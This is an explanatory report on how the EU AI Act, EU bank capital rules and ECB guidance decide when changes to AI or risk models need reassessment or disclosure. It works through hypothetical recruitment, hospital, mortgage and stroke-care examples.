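Under the EU AI Act, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change to its purpose or a change that affects whether it meets the Act's requirements. By contrast, an approval rule based on accuracy scores cannot detect when people put a system to a new use. No company has yet had to apply the Act's test, because the related duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

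### High-risk systems and conformity assessment

The test mainly concerns high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if product law requires an outside body to assess that product. It can also serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the invented shop tool would be high-risk.

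Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Medical devices that need an outside assessment get it from an organisation called a notified body. The provider of a recruitment tool does the assessment itself, since biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need a notified body. If the shop recruitment tool needed a new assessment, its provider would therefore check its own work again. A national market surveillance authority might inspect the result later.

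### What counts as a substantial modification

The definition is in Article 3(23), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A modification is substantial if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Has the system itself changed since it went on the market or into service?
2. Was the change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment"?
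3. Does the change affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed?

The law then treats the result as a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment.

The word "affect" in Article 3(23) is a problem because it also covers updates that improve compliance. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, the test is whether the hazard has changed or the risk has increased, but the article has no such condition. Recital 128 goes further than the article by calling for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, for example a change of operating system. A provider that changed the operating system and showed by testing that nothing else had changed would not need a new assessment under the article, but might need one under the recital. The article should prevail, since a recital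 can help interpret a rule but cannot replace it.

Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer whose modified product needs a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) exempts some changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn in service. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act therefore allows an approved range of change, much like the FDA's plans for medical devices.

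The recital explains "learn" as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This describes online learning well but fits periodic retraining less well, because staff train, test and release each version. However, a provider doesn't need the exemption for periodic retraining that it planned in its first assessment, because the second question in the definition already excludes planned changes.

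The Act is less clear about how precise the plan must be. Suppose the shop tool's provider writes that it "will retrain the model to maintain performance". Almost any later version would fit that sentence. An authority could check a more specific plan, such as one to retrain every quarter on applications for the same jobs and release a version only if its accuracy stays within one percentage point of the assessed version's, overall and for each age group. The Act requires the provider to determine the changes in advance, which the first plan hardly does, but it sets no standard form for a plan and no pass marks.

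### Five changes to a recruitment tool

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies the test to a system very like the invented shop tool. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series it belongs to. In the paper's example, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants against a profile for entry-level shop jobs, and the vendor has assessed it for that purpose. The retailer or the vendor then changes something.

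| Change | Who makes it | Does it need a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating employees for promotion, with new data and video analysis | Retailer | Almost certainly, unless the first assessment covered it |
| Ranking applicants for every job the company advertises | Retailer | Disputed |
| Retraining on the latest twelve months of applications | Retailer | No if planned; otherwise disputed |
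| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer | Disputed |
| A newer general-purpose model inside the tool | Vendor | Probably, unless planned |

The promotion case is the clearest. Annex III lists recruitment and promotion as separate uses, and Schnurr treats a move from one listed use to another as substantial. The retailer also feeds the model performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate it, and adds a function that judges candidates from video. If that function inferred emotions from people's faces, it could also fall under the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces, in which case a new assessment would not make it legal.

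The answer is less clear if the retailer changes only the use. The regional manager in the invented supermarket chain ran existing employees through the tool without changing it, and the test in Article 3(23) applies only to changes to the system. The Act forbids what he did, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, but on a literal reading it does not require anyone to reassess the tool for that use.

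Extending the tool to all jobs raises the same difficulty, because the retailer adds no data or functions. The expansion also stays within one listed use, recruitment, and Schnurr says the Commission needs to explain how large an expansion must be to count. The purpose does seem to have changed, because the vendor assessed the tool for entry-level shop jobs and the Act's definition of intended purpose includes the specific context of use. Test results for shelf-stackers are very weak evidence of how well the tool ranks accountants.

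If the vendor's original assessment described yearly retraining on the same kind of data, with limits on the results, a retrained version within those limits needs no new assessment. If it did not, whether the new version needs one depends on how retraining changes the rankings. Schnurr notes that performance may shift slightly between demographic groups, and nobody has said how much of a shift would affect compliance.

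The vendor built the settings for scoring weights and the shortlist, so it clearly foresaw that customers would use them. But it may not have assessed every value they could choose. A retailer that gave weekend availability most of the weight might push carers and parents down the list, even though no code or training data had changed. A sensible vendor would test a range of values and have the software reject any outside it.

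Replacing the model is a bigger step than retraining it. In Schnurr's example, the new model significantly changes the tool's accuracy, which is one of the Act's requirements. The exemption for learning systems fits poorly because the tool has not learned anything from its use. The vendor might have planned the replacement, but it could not have tested a model that did not yet exist. At most, it could have set in advance the tests that any replacement must pass. The FDA accepts that kind of planning for some updates, but the EU has not said whether it will.

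### Trying an update on real applicants

Before releasing the new model, the vendor might want to run an A/B test on live vacancies. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr points out that an authority could see such a trial either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. In the second case, the vendor might need a new conformity assessment before running the trial, even though the trial would provide the best evidence for that assessment.

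Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems but requires a testing plan, registration, oversight and the informed consent of the people involved. Applicants may not feel free to refuse consent because they want the job. The vendor could avoid this problem by running the new version on past applications without showing recruiters the results, but it would not see how recruiters react to the new rankings.

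### When the deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. The retailer with the promotion tool would need its own conformity assessment, technical documentation, quality management system and monitoring plan. The vendor stops being the provider of the retailer's modified system but remains the provider for its other customers.

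The retailer did not build the model and can hardly do this without the vendor's help, so the vendor must cooperate. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) specifies that this includes providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. It also adds fines for breaching these duties of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. This exception seems not to help the vendor of a recruitment tool, because such a tool is already high-risk.

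Responsibility for a system can pass to a company that modifies it without the original vendor knowing. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require the company to tell the vendor. The vendor could then test its next routine update only on job applications and send it to a tool that the company now uses to evaluate employees on video.

The rule gives deployers a good reason not to repurpose a system casually, but it depends on them realising when they are doing so. A human resources department that turns on a new feature may not realise that this has made it an AI provider.

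### Why general-purpose systems have no baseline

Article 25 also covers systems that were not originally high-risk. If a company uses a general-purpose chatbot to build a tool that filters CVs and returns a ranked shortlist, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it makes no technical change to the chatbot.

Schnurr's harder example is a company that gives all its employees a chatbot as a general assistant. People in human resources still rank applicants themselves, but they ask the chatbot to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills and degrees. In another example, university teachers use such a chatbot to draft exam questions and model answers, then grade the exams by hand. An authority could compare the shop tool's current use with the purpose in its first assessment, but nobody made such an assessment of the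 chatbot, so there is no approved purpose to compare its use with.

Thousands of ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk systems if any use of a chatbot to help with recruitment met the test. But if the test required a formal decision to automate hiring, a company could gradually let the chatbot choose its staff without ever meeting it. The Act partly deals with this by exempting some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, which might cover summarising one CV. A table comparing ten candidates is much closer to a hiring decision, and employees can move from asking for summaries to asking for comparisons in an afternoon.

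Agents make this problem worse. Suppose a manager tells an agent to "get the vacancy in the Lyon store filled" and it decides by itself to score the applicants. Article 25 depends on someone having modified the system's purpose, but the manager did not ask for scoring and the provider sold a general assistant. Schnurr considers the rule poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

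The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) would put more of the responsibility on providers of general systems. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, in the newsletter datalawgy, a system's intended purpose would include high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. A provider covered by this rule would have to assess the system for high-risk uses, which would create the missing baseline. Most providers would probably prefer to exclude the uses clearly, and customers who ignored the exclusion would then be responsible.

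### Feedback loops and monitoring after release

Some of the Act's duties apply whether or not a change is substantial. Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the system's later inputs, and must mitigate any feedback loops that remain. The shop tool has this fault when it learns from recruiters' clicks. Its provider could place a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants near the top, or train the tool on job performance instead of clicks.

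The article is a looser fit for the invented hospital ward, where retraining on accurate records produced a model that underestimated the danger. An authority could reasonably read the article to cover this case, since the retrained model's outputs are biased, but the text seems to have been written for a different problem.

The rule on feedback loops may also leave a gap for periodic retraining. If "continue to learn" means automatic adaptation here too, a provider whose staff retrain the model by hand every month could argue that the rule does not apply, even though manual retraining creates the same loop. The provider would still have to meet the general requirement that a system stay accurate throughout its life.

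Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, check that the system still meets the requirements and, where relevant, examine how it interacts with other AI systems. The technical documentation must include a monitoring plan. The article does not specify which measurements to chart or how large a drop in performance should trigger an alert, so it leaves open the questions about baselines that troubled participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops.

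Much of the evidence has to come from deployers. They must monitor the system as the instructions describe, inform the provider where relevant, and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events that help identify a possible substantial modification. The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of certain biometric systems, so the provider of a recruitment tool, for example, has to work out which entries would reveal a new use.

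### A permitted update that harms another system

Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors before, during and after surgery. System A estimates each patient's risk of death or major complications. System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, with more cautious doses for patients whom A rates as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward for signs of deterioration, with tight alarm thresholds for A's high-risk patients and loose ones for the rest, to reduce needless alarms for nurses. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

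A's vendor retrains A on data from a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a plan the vendor made in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the risk scores that B and C receive now mean something different from the scores their vendors used in validation.

C can get worse while A gets better, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 elderly patients, 80 will deteriorate. C catches 90 per cent of deteriorations with tight thresholds and 60 per cent with loose ones. The old version of A gave 200 of the 1,000 patients a risk of 20 per cent when their true risk was 10 per cent. The update corrects this, so they drop below the 12 per cent cut-off for the high-risk class.

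| | Patients with tight thresholds | Patients with loose thresholds | Deteriorations C catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 400, of whom 60 deteriorate | 600, of whom 20 deteriorate | 54 + 12 = 66 |
| After the update | 200, of whom 40 deteriorate | 800, of whom 40 deteriorate | 36 + 24 = 60 |

C now misses 20 deteriorations instead of 14, although nobody has changed it. Its vendor had tuned the loose thresholds for a group in which about 3 per cent of patients deteriorate, but 5 per cent do in the new group.

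Article 3(23) applies to one system at a time. A changed as planned and C did not change, so neither needs a new assessment under this test. The hospital connected the two, but it is unclear whether that makes the hospital the provider of a combined system.

The other duties help more here. C's vendor has to monitor how its system interacts with others, and Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from such interaction. But C's vendor can respond to a change in A only if it knows about it. Article 25 requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, but these might not help when the hospital itself connected the systems.

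The hospital is in the best position to prevent the harm. It could delay A's update while it runs the new scores through C on last year's patients and asks C's vendor to adjust the thresholds. To do this, it needs advance notice of the update, the right to delay it, and a list of the systems that use A's output. A's vendor could also include known downstream systems in its plan, but cannot test a rival's product without access to it.

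### The incentive to describe everything broadly

The first assessment determines what later counts as a change. Schnurr calls its breadth a strategic choice for providers, because it determines who will bear the burden of reassessment. If the vendor assesses its tool for "ranking applicants for any job", the retailer can easily extend it to accountants. If the assessment covers only entry-level shop jobs, the retailer risks becoming a provider by doing the same. Both companies therefore have a reason to prefer a broad assessment, and they negotiate it without the applicants.

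A broad purpose makes an honest assessment more work. For a recruitment tool meant for any job, the provider needs suitable data and test results for many occupations and has to consider the risks in all of them. It is also responsible if the tool works badly for one of them, such as pilots. This should restrain a careful company, but it will do less to restrain one that states a broad purpose and tests only a narrow one, particularly since no outside body reviews a recruitment tool before it goes on sale.

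The FDA has more control over this because its reviewers read each plan. For recruitment tools, the EU relies on market surveillance authorities to object afterwards. A good rule would be for these authorities to count a use or a change as assessed only if the provider has test results for it, or a test with a pass mark set in advance. The provider would then gain nothing from the broad description alone.

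### Numbers and lists, or judgement

Companies that update software every few weeks want to know beforehand whether an update is substantial. Schnurr suggests that the Commission offer general criteria, such as new functions that bring new risks, and lists of changes that usually do or do not qualify, with numerical thresholds where feasible. EU guidance on medical devices offers one model, with a flowchart and examples of significant and minor software changes. Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, offers another, with a list of factors to consider, such as whether an update makes new kinds of attack possible.

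Lists and numbers would help engineers, who usually make these decisions, and would make authorities in 27 countries more likely to give the same answer. They would also make the rule easier to enforce against a company that always judges its own updates to be minor.

A single numerical threshold for all systems would work badly. Suppose an update counts as substantial if accuracy falls by two percentage points. If 5 per cent of job applicants are over 55 and a hiring tool's accuracy for them falls from 80 to 60 per cent, overall accuracy falls by only one point and the update needs no new assessment. A fall of 1.9 points would also need none in a system that detects when patients are deteriorating, where it could lead to deaths. Lists of minor and substantial changes have a different weakness, because the same kind of change can be harmless or serious. Retraining the hiring tool on last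 year's applications would be minor in most years, but perhaps not after a year in which the company hired almost no women.

Schnurr favours a combination of approaches, warning that rigid criteria may soon be out of date and that too broad a reading of the test would discourage companies from improving their systems. A combination seems right, provided that any numerical thresholds come from each provider's first assessment rather than from the EU. The provider knows which groups its system affects and which errors matter, and its original results give a fixed point of comparison for later versions. Lists can settle obvious cases, such as adding video analysis, but deciding whether a system's purpose has changed will usually require judgement.

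None of this stops small updates from adding up. Article 3(23) refers back to the first assessment, which helps, but it covers "a change" and does not require anyone to add several together. Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, but notes that this would add to the cost of compliance. The cost should be modest for a provider that already monitors its system under Article 72. Once a year, the provider could run the current version and the originally assessed one on the same recent cases. Without such a check, a company could comply at every update while its system gradually declined, as in the simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon.

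### The law in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Parliament and Council postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation did not change Articles 3(23), 15(4) and 43(4).

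It did remove the Commission's duty to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, which gives providers of recruitment tools three months to use it. For medical devices and some other products, the Commission can also limit certain duties, including those in Articles 15 and 25, where the law covering the product protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases, so the rules for Schnurr's hospital may still change.

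The Commission does not appear to have published its guidelines on substantial modification. In May 2026 it released draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, three months after the final version was due. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only classification and that guidance on companies' duties will follow. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Standards are also late, and only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A provider's quality management system must include procedures for handling modifications, but those procedures still need a test for when a change requires a new assessment.

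If the provider of the shop tool starts selling it before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once the tool's design changes significantly after that date. The provider can go on selling new copies of the same model without triggering those duties. The Act does not specify whether "significant changes" in design means the same as a substantial modification, or whether a system that learns from its users changes its design by learning. If learning does not change the design, a recruitment tool released in November 2027 could go on learning from recruiters' clicks for years without a conformity assessment. The Act sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but none for systems intended for supermarkets.

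## How bank regulators grade changes to risk models

Since 2014, EU banking law has set numerical thresholds for grading changes to the models that banks use to estimate how risky their loans are. The three grades are changes that need a supervisor's approval, changes the bank must announce beforehand, and changes it can report afterwards. The EU AI Act gives providers no such thresholds for deciding whether a change needs a new assessment.

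### Why a bank may want a lower risk estimate

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. The legal minimum is 8 per cent of the bank's risk-weighted assets, the total of its loans and other assets after multiplying each by a risk weight. Some banks use standard weights set in law. Others have permission to calculate weights from their own models. For home loans, the formula is

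risk weight = 12.5 × LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √0.15 · Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √0.85) − PD]

PD is the estimated probability that a borrower defaults within a year, LGD is the share of the loan the bank would then lose, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term in square brackets is the extra share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that it is expected only once in a thousand years.

Suppose a bank has €40 billion of home loans, with a 1 per cent probability of default and an expected loss of 20 per cent of the amount owed when a borrower defaults. The risk weight is 25 per cent, which gives €10 billion of risk-weighted assets. If a retrained model puts the probability of default at 0.8 per cent, risk-weighted assets fall to €8.6 billion and the minimum capital requirement falls by about €110 million. The bank can use that money to support more lending or pay it to shareholders,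 although its borrowers are the same people as before.

The lower estimate may be right, but the bank that gains from it also built the model. EU law therefore requires banks to get permission to use such a model and to make material changes to it. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a study of German banks, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that banks using their own models systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain.

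### The three grades

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* sets the grades. A change falls into one of the two stricter grades if it crosses a numerical threshold or appears on a list.

| Grade | Fall in risk-weighted assets | Examples from the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | At least 1.5% of the whole bank's, or 15% of those the model covers | Changing the definition of default; significantly changing how the model ranks borrowers |
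| Notice at least two months before use | At least 5% of those the model covers | Changing data sources; adding more than the latest year's data |
| Report afterwards, at least once a year | Anything smaller | Everything not on a list |

During the two months, the supervisor can reclassify the change as material, and it then needs approval. A bank that is unsure of the grade must choose the strictest one that might apply.

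Suppose a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets retrains three models, and none of the changes is on a list.

| Model | Risk-weighted assets before and after | Fall for the model | Fall for the bank | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | €30bn to €28.2bn | 6% | 1.8% | Approval |
| Home loans | €10bn to €8.6bn | 14% | 1.4% | Notice |
| Credit cards | €4bn to €3.9bn | 2.5% | 0.1% | Report |

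The company model needs approval because it covers so much of the bank, even though its figure moved much less than the home loan model's. The home loan model's estimate of defaults fell by a fifth, but that change was still just below both approval thresholds.

Only falls in risk-weighted assets count towards these thresholds. If a retrained model doubled its risk estimate for self-employed borrowers and left its other estimates unchanged, risk-weighted assets would rise, so no threshold would apply, even if the bank then stopped lending to those borrowers. The change in how the model ranks borrowers might still require approval, but the bank itself defines how much of a change is significant.

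### Whether retraining is a change

The 2014 regulation leaves some doubt about retraining. Its preamble excludes the "on-going alignment of the models to the calculation data-set used", as long as the bank keeps to its approved methods, and a bank might take that as permission to retrain freely. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for banks, proposed a revision to remove this doubt in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026). Under the draft, recalculating the model from new data counts as a change even if the method stays the same, but using new data to rate current borrowers does not. A bank that adds the latest year's data only has to report it afterwards, unless the result crosses a threshold or meets another test. A bank that goes further, for example by adding older years, has to give notice beforehand.

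Banks objected that this could discourage machine learning. The EBA replied that credit risk, unlike market risk, is not supposed to change often, so a model's parameters should generally be stable, and a bank that updates them frequently should analyse why. Cursor, by contrast, treats a new version of Composer every five hours as a strength.

The draft keeps the thresholds of 1.5, 15 and 5 per cent for changes to a model but shortens the list of changes that always need approval. For instance, a bank would usually only have to notify the regulator when it adds a new risk factor, but it would still need approval to replace a simple linear model with a neural network.

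It would also require approval for using a model on new kinds of loan if their risk-weighted assets equalled 15 per cent or more of those the model already covered, whether or not the bank's capital requirement fell. The home loan model covers €10 billion of risk-weighted assets, so extending it to landlords' loans with risk-weighted assets of €1.6 billion would need approval. A smaller extension would need it too, unless the bank could prove that the model's data were representative of the new loans and the whole bank's risk-weighted assets fell by less than 1.5 per cent. This threshold is a trigger for scope drift itself, because it measures how much of the model's work is new. The EU AI Act leaves that to judgement when a retailer extends a hiring tool to more jobs.

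The EBA sent the draft to the European Commission on 30 March 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). In July, the 2014 regulation, as amended in 2015, was still in force.

### The rule against splitting

Article 3(3) of the regulation forbids banks from avoiding approval by making a large change in several steps. A material change "shall not be split into several changes or extensions of lower materiality", so a bank that plans to cut a model's risk-weighted assets by 16 per cent cannot make four cuts of about 4 per cent each and report them afterwards.

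The rule works less well when small changes add up to a large one that nobody planned. Suppose the home loan model retrains itself every month, and each update happens to lower its risk-weighted assets by 1 per cent. The total fall passes 5 per cent after six months and 15 per cent after 17, but no update comes near a threshold. The bank could argue that it never had a large change to split. The regulation also measures the fall "before and after the change", which can be read as a comparison with last month's version instead of the approved one. The same kind of comparison let quality decline in the simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon.

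The list may stop this bank before the rule on splitting does. Monthly retraining probably goes beyond adding new data once a year, so the bank would have to give two months' notice of every update, which makes a monthly cycle impractical. But if the bank retrains once a year and each version lowers the figure by 4 per cent, it can report each change afterwards, and the total reduction passes 15 per cent in the fourth year.

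The EBA's draft would strengthen the rule by requiring banks to assess "modifications of the same nature" as one change. Repeated retraining by the same method fits that description well. But the draft doesn't specify how far back a bank must add up such changes. A bank with a phased plan lasting more than a year could also assess the parts separately after notifying its supervisor.

It also creates a new difficulty, because banks would have to assess different changes together if they made them at the same time. A bank could pair a change that lowers risk-weighted assets by 16 per cent with an unrelated one that raises them by 4 per cent, and the net effect would be below 15 per cent. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, tells banks not to combine unrelated changes. The draft does require banks to break down the effect of each change, so the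 supervisor could at least see both figures.

### What the ECB asks of models that update themselves

In July 2025, the ECB (2025) published a revised guide to internal models that clarified its approach to machine learning. The current edition, from June 2026, directly addresses models that adapt automatically (ECB, 2026). The ECB says a bank should justify using such a model and monitor how updates affect its results, its logic and the decisions that depend on it. The bank should block any automatic update that needs approval or prior notice. Its monitoring should also show when automatic updates that are each too small to need approval have added up to a material change.

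That expectation covers the monthly home loan model, so the bank would have to stop the sixth update and give notice. But the ECB doesn't specify which earlier version the bank should compare each update with. The sensible choice is the last version the supervisor approved. Each month, the bank could run that version and the new one on the same current loans, so that a change in the loans would not be mistaken for a change in the model. Giving notice should not reset the comparison, or three falls of just over 5 per cent could add up to more than 15 per cent without approval.

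The guide explains how the ECB applies the law and does not add to it, so a bank could meet the legal requirements in another way. Still, a bank that lets its model update automatically and keeps no running total would struggle to explain how it knows when to ask for approval.

In the guide, the ECB also wants banks to define the intended applications, functions and limits of a machine-learning model in their internal policies. It generally treats the first switch from a mostly traditional model to machine learning as material. It expects developers to store the random seeds used in training, and sometimes the order of the training data, so that someone else can rebuild the same version. It also warns that banks adapting a capital model for other uses might update it more often or add information, such as social media activity, that could introduce discrimination.

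### Delays, and the reform of October 2026

The approval system became slow. Banks told the EBA that approval had sometimes taken several years, and Koranyi reported for Reuters that a bank could have to run its old and new models side by side for long periods while waiting. The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, more than 90 per cent of them triggered by banks' requests for a new model or a material change, according to the announcement of its reform (ECB, 2026). Some of those changes were meant to fix faults that the ECB itself had found, so a bank waiting for approval could have to keep using a model that it and the ECB both knew was defective.

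Working through the queue of applications also left supervisors less time for models that nobody had asked to change. A model can become dangerous because the economy has changed, and a system that responds mainly to applications will tend to miss this danger.

The EBA rejected the simplest remedy, which was to drop the lists and keep only the thresholds, because some fundamental changes affect capital only at a different stage of the business cycle. A model that ranks borrowers badly in a recession may give almost the same total as its predecessor while the economy is growing. The EBA estimated that, without the lists, about 70 per cent of the material changes of the previous three years would not have been classed as material, which suggests that most had been classed that way because of the lists rather than the thresholds. It also considered lower thresholds, but expected them to produce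 mostly false alarms.

Since 1 October 2026, the ECB has let banks start using most materially changed models soon after they submit a complete application. The bank's own control function must first credibly confirm that the model complies with the rules. If the new model gives lower risk weights, a floor keeps them at no less than 98 per cent of their current level until the ECB has inspected the model on site. For the company loan model in the example, risk-weighted assets would fall from €30 billion to €29.4 billion instead of €28.2 billion, so the bank would at first save about €48 million of capital instead of €144 million. If the bank extends an approved model to new loans, the floor is 100 per cent, so it saves nothing until the inspection. The ECB can still make a bank wait in sensitive cases.

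The floor is a good way to handle the delays because it removes most of the reward for an optimistic model without blocking a useful one. It resembles the limits on the F-15's networks, which could act immediately but only within a narrow range. The floor protects capital but not borrowers. If the bank also uses the new ratings to decide who gets a loan, a mistaken rating can lead to a refusal on the first day.

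It is too early to tell whether the faster route lets more bad models through. The ECB defends it partly on the grounds that its review of banks' models between 2016 and 2021 made them more reliable. The corrections that followed that review raised banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, which also shows why outside inspection was necessary.

### The US approach

American guidance on model risk has relied on banks to validate their own changes, while supervisors examine how well they do it. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set out this approach in 2011. They called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed. Banks were expected to validate material changes and review each model at least once a year, but the guidance contained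 no percentages like the EU's and did not require banks to get approval before changing a model.

The guidance was also broader than the EU regulation, since it covered models used for purposes such as pricing loans as well as those that determine capital. A bank could repair a faulty model without waiting years for an inspector. But the bank decided which changes counted as material, and an examiner might not look at a change until long after it had affected customers. The ECB's reform moves Europe some way towards this approach by relying on the bank's own check first, but it keeps the fixed thresholds and limits what the bank can gain before anyone else has checked the change.

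### What a single figure makes possible

Risk-weighted assets give bank supervisors a common unit for adding up the effects of a dozen changes, comparing a mortgage model with a credit card model, and setting a floor at 98 per cent. A bank can also calculate the effect of an update before release by running the old and new models on today's loans, whereas a hospital may need months of outcomes to measure the effect. Supervisors know to worry about decreases in risk-weighted assets, because the bank gains from them.

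The thresholds work because they determine only when someone should review a model. The reviewer then judges whether it is accurate, because the size of a change doesn't show this. A fall of 14 per cent may correct an earlier error, and a model whose total has not changed may now underestimate the risk of one group of borrowers and overestimate that of another.

Fairness in hiring has no such unit. The provider of the shop tool cannot offset a wrongly rejected carer against a wrongly favoured graduate, and nobody could enforce a rule that fairness stay at or above 98 per cent of its current level. But the provider could use the same method of comparison. Suppose it runs the approved version and a retrained one on last year's 1,000 applicants, and the approved version shortlists 250. If the retrained version replaces 30 of them, 12 per cent of the shortlist has changed. A rule could require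 a new assessment when the change reaches 10 per cent. The change would be measured from the approved version, so that small updates add up, and counted separately for each group of applicants.

The provider would have that figure the same day, without waiting to learn how anyone did in the job. It would have to count both rises and falls in ranking, since neither is the safe direction. An assessor would then have to find out whether the 30 newcomers were better choices than the people they displaced. A bank supervisor can postpone that kind of judgment by holding back the capital, but the shop has nothing similar to hold back, because it has to interview one group or the other.

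## Telling users and the public that a system or its use has changed

A bank has to warn its supervisor about a significant change to a risk model, but a doctor may get no warning when the software she relies on starts giving different advice. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines this problem using a hypothetical system for emergency stroke care. The system uses brain scans and details such as the patient's age and when the symptoms began to recommend treating the patient on the spot, transferring them to a specialist stroke centre, or monitoring them and reassessing later.

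After eight months, new software on the hospitals' CT scanners slightly changes the data the system receives. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall accuracy improves a little, and the update stays within the limits of the original assessment, so it needs no new approval under the EU AI Act. But the model now gives more weight to maps of blood flow in the brain. It recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate strokes, and its recommendation switches between treatment and transfer in more borderline cases.

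Emergency doctors have no time to investigate a model, so they rely on their experience of when it tends to be right. In Ferrario and Hatherley's scenario, the update makes some of that experience out of date. Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps under observation a patient who should have gone to the stroke centre, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew the system's advice had changed.

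Update opacity occurs when a user can't tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. Sometimes nobody recorded what changed. If a record does exist, a doctor using the system may be unable to get to it during a shift, or it may be too technical to help her decide what to do. A good explanation of today's recommendation doesn't solve the problem, because she needs to understand how the new version differs from the old one.

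### Deciding which changes to announce

Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users about an update when

Δ(m₀, m₁) > ε

The list m₀ contains measurements of the system when it went into service, m₁ contains the same measurements taken after the update, and Δ is the distance between the two lists. The threshold, ε, is smaller than the change that would require a new assessment. One simple way to calculate the distance is to add up the sizes of the differences.

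The following figures for the stroke system are invented. Sensitivity here means the share of patients who need a transfer for whom the system recommends one.

| Measure | At approval | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Sensitivity for patients over 75 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Share of over-75s recommended for transfer | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
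| Total distance | | | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.10, the provider has to tell users about the update. With a threshold of 0.15, it doesn't.

The choice of measures matters just as much. Without the transfer share, the distance would be only 0.03. If the provider measured transfers among all patients, and over-75s were a fifth of them, the transfer share would rise by about 0.02 and the distance would be about 0.05. A long list of measures can cause the opposite problem, since a dozen extra measures that each moved by 0.01 would trigger a notice by themselves.

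The distance also depends on the units used. If the list included the average wait for a recommendation in minutes, one extra minute would add 1 to the distance, about seven times the total in the table. The provider could instead divide each difference by the measure's usual month-to-month variation. If accuracy usually varies by 0.005 and the transfer share by 0.055, both changes would count as 2, even though doctors would notice only the change in transfers.

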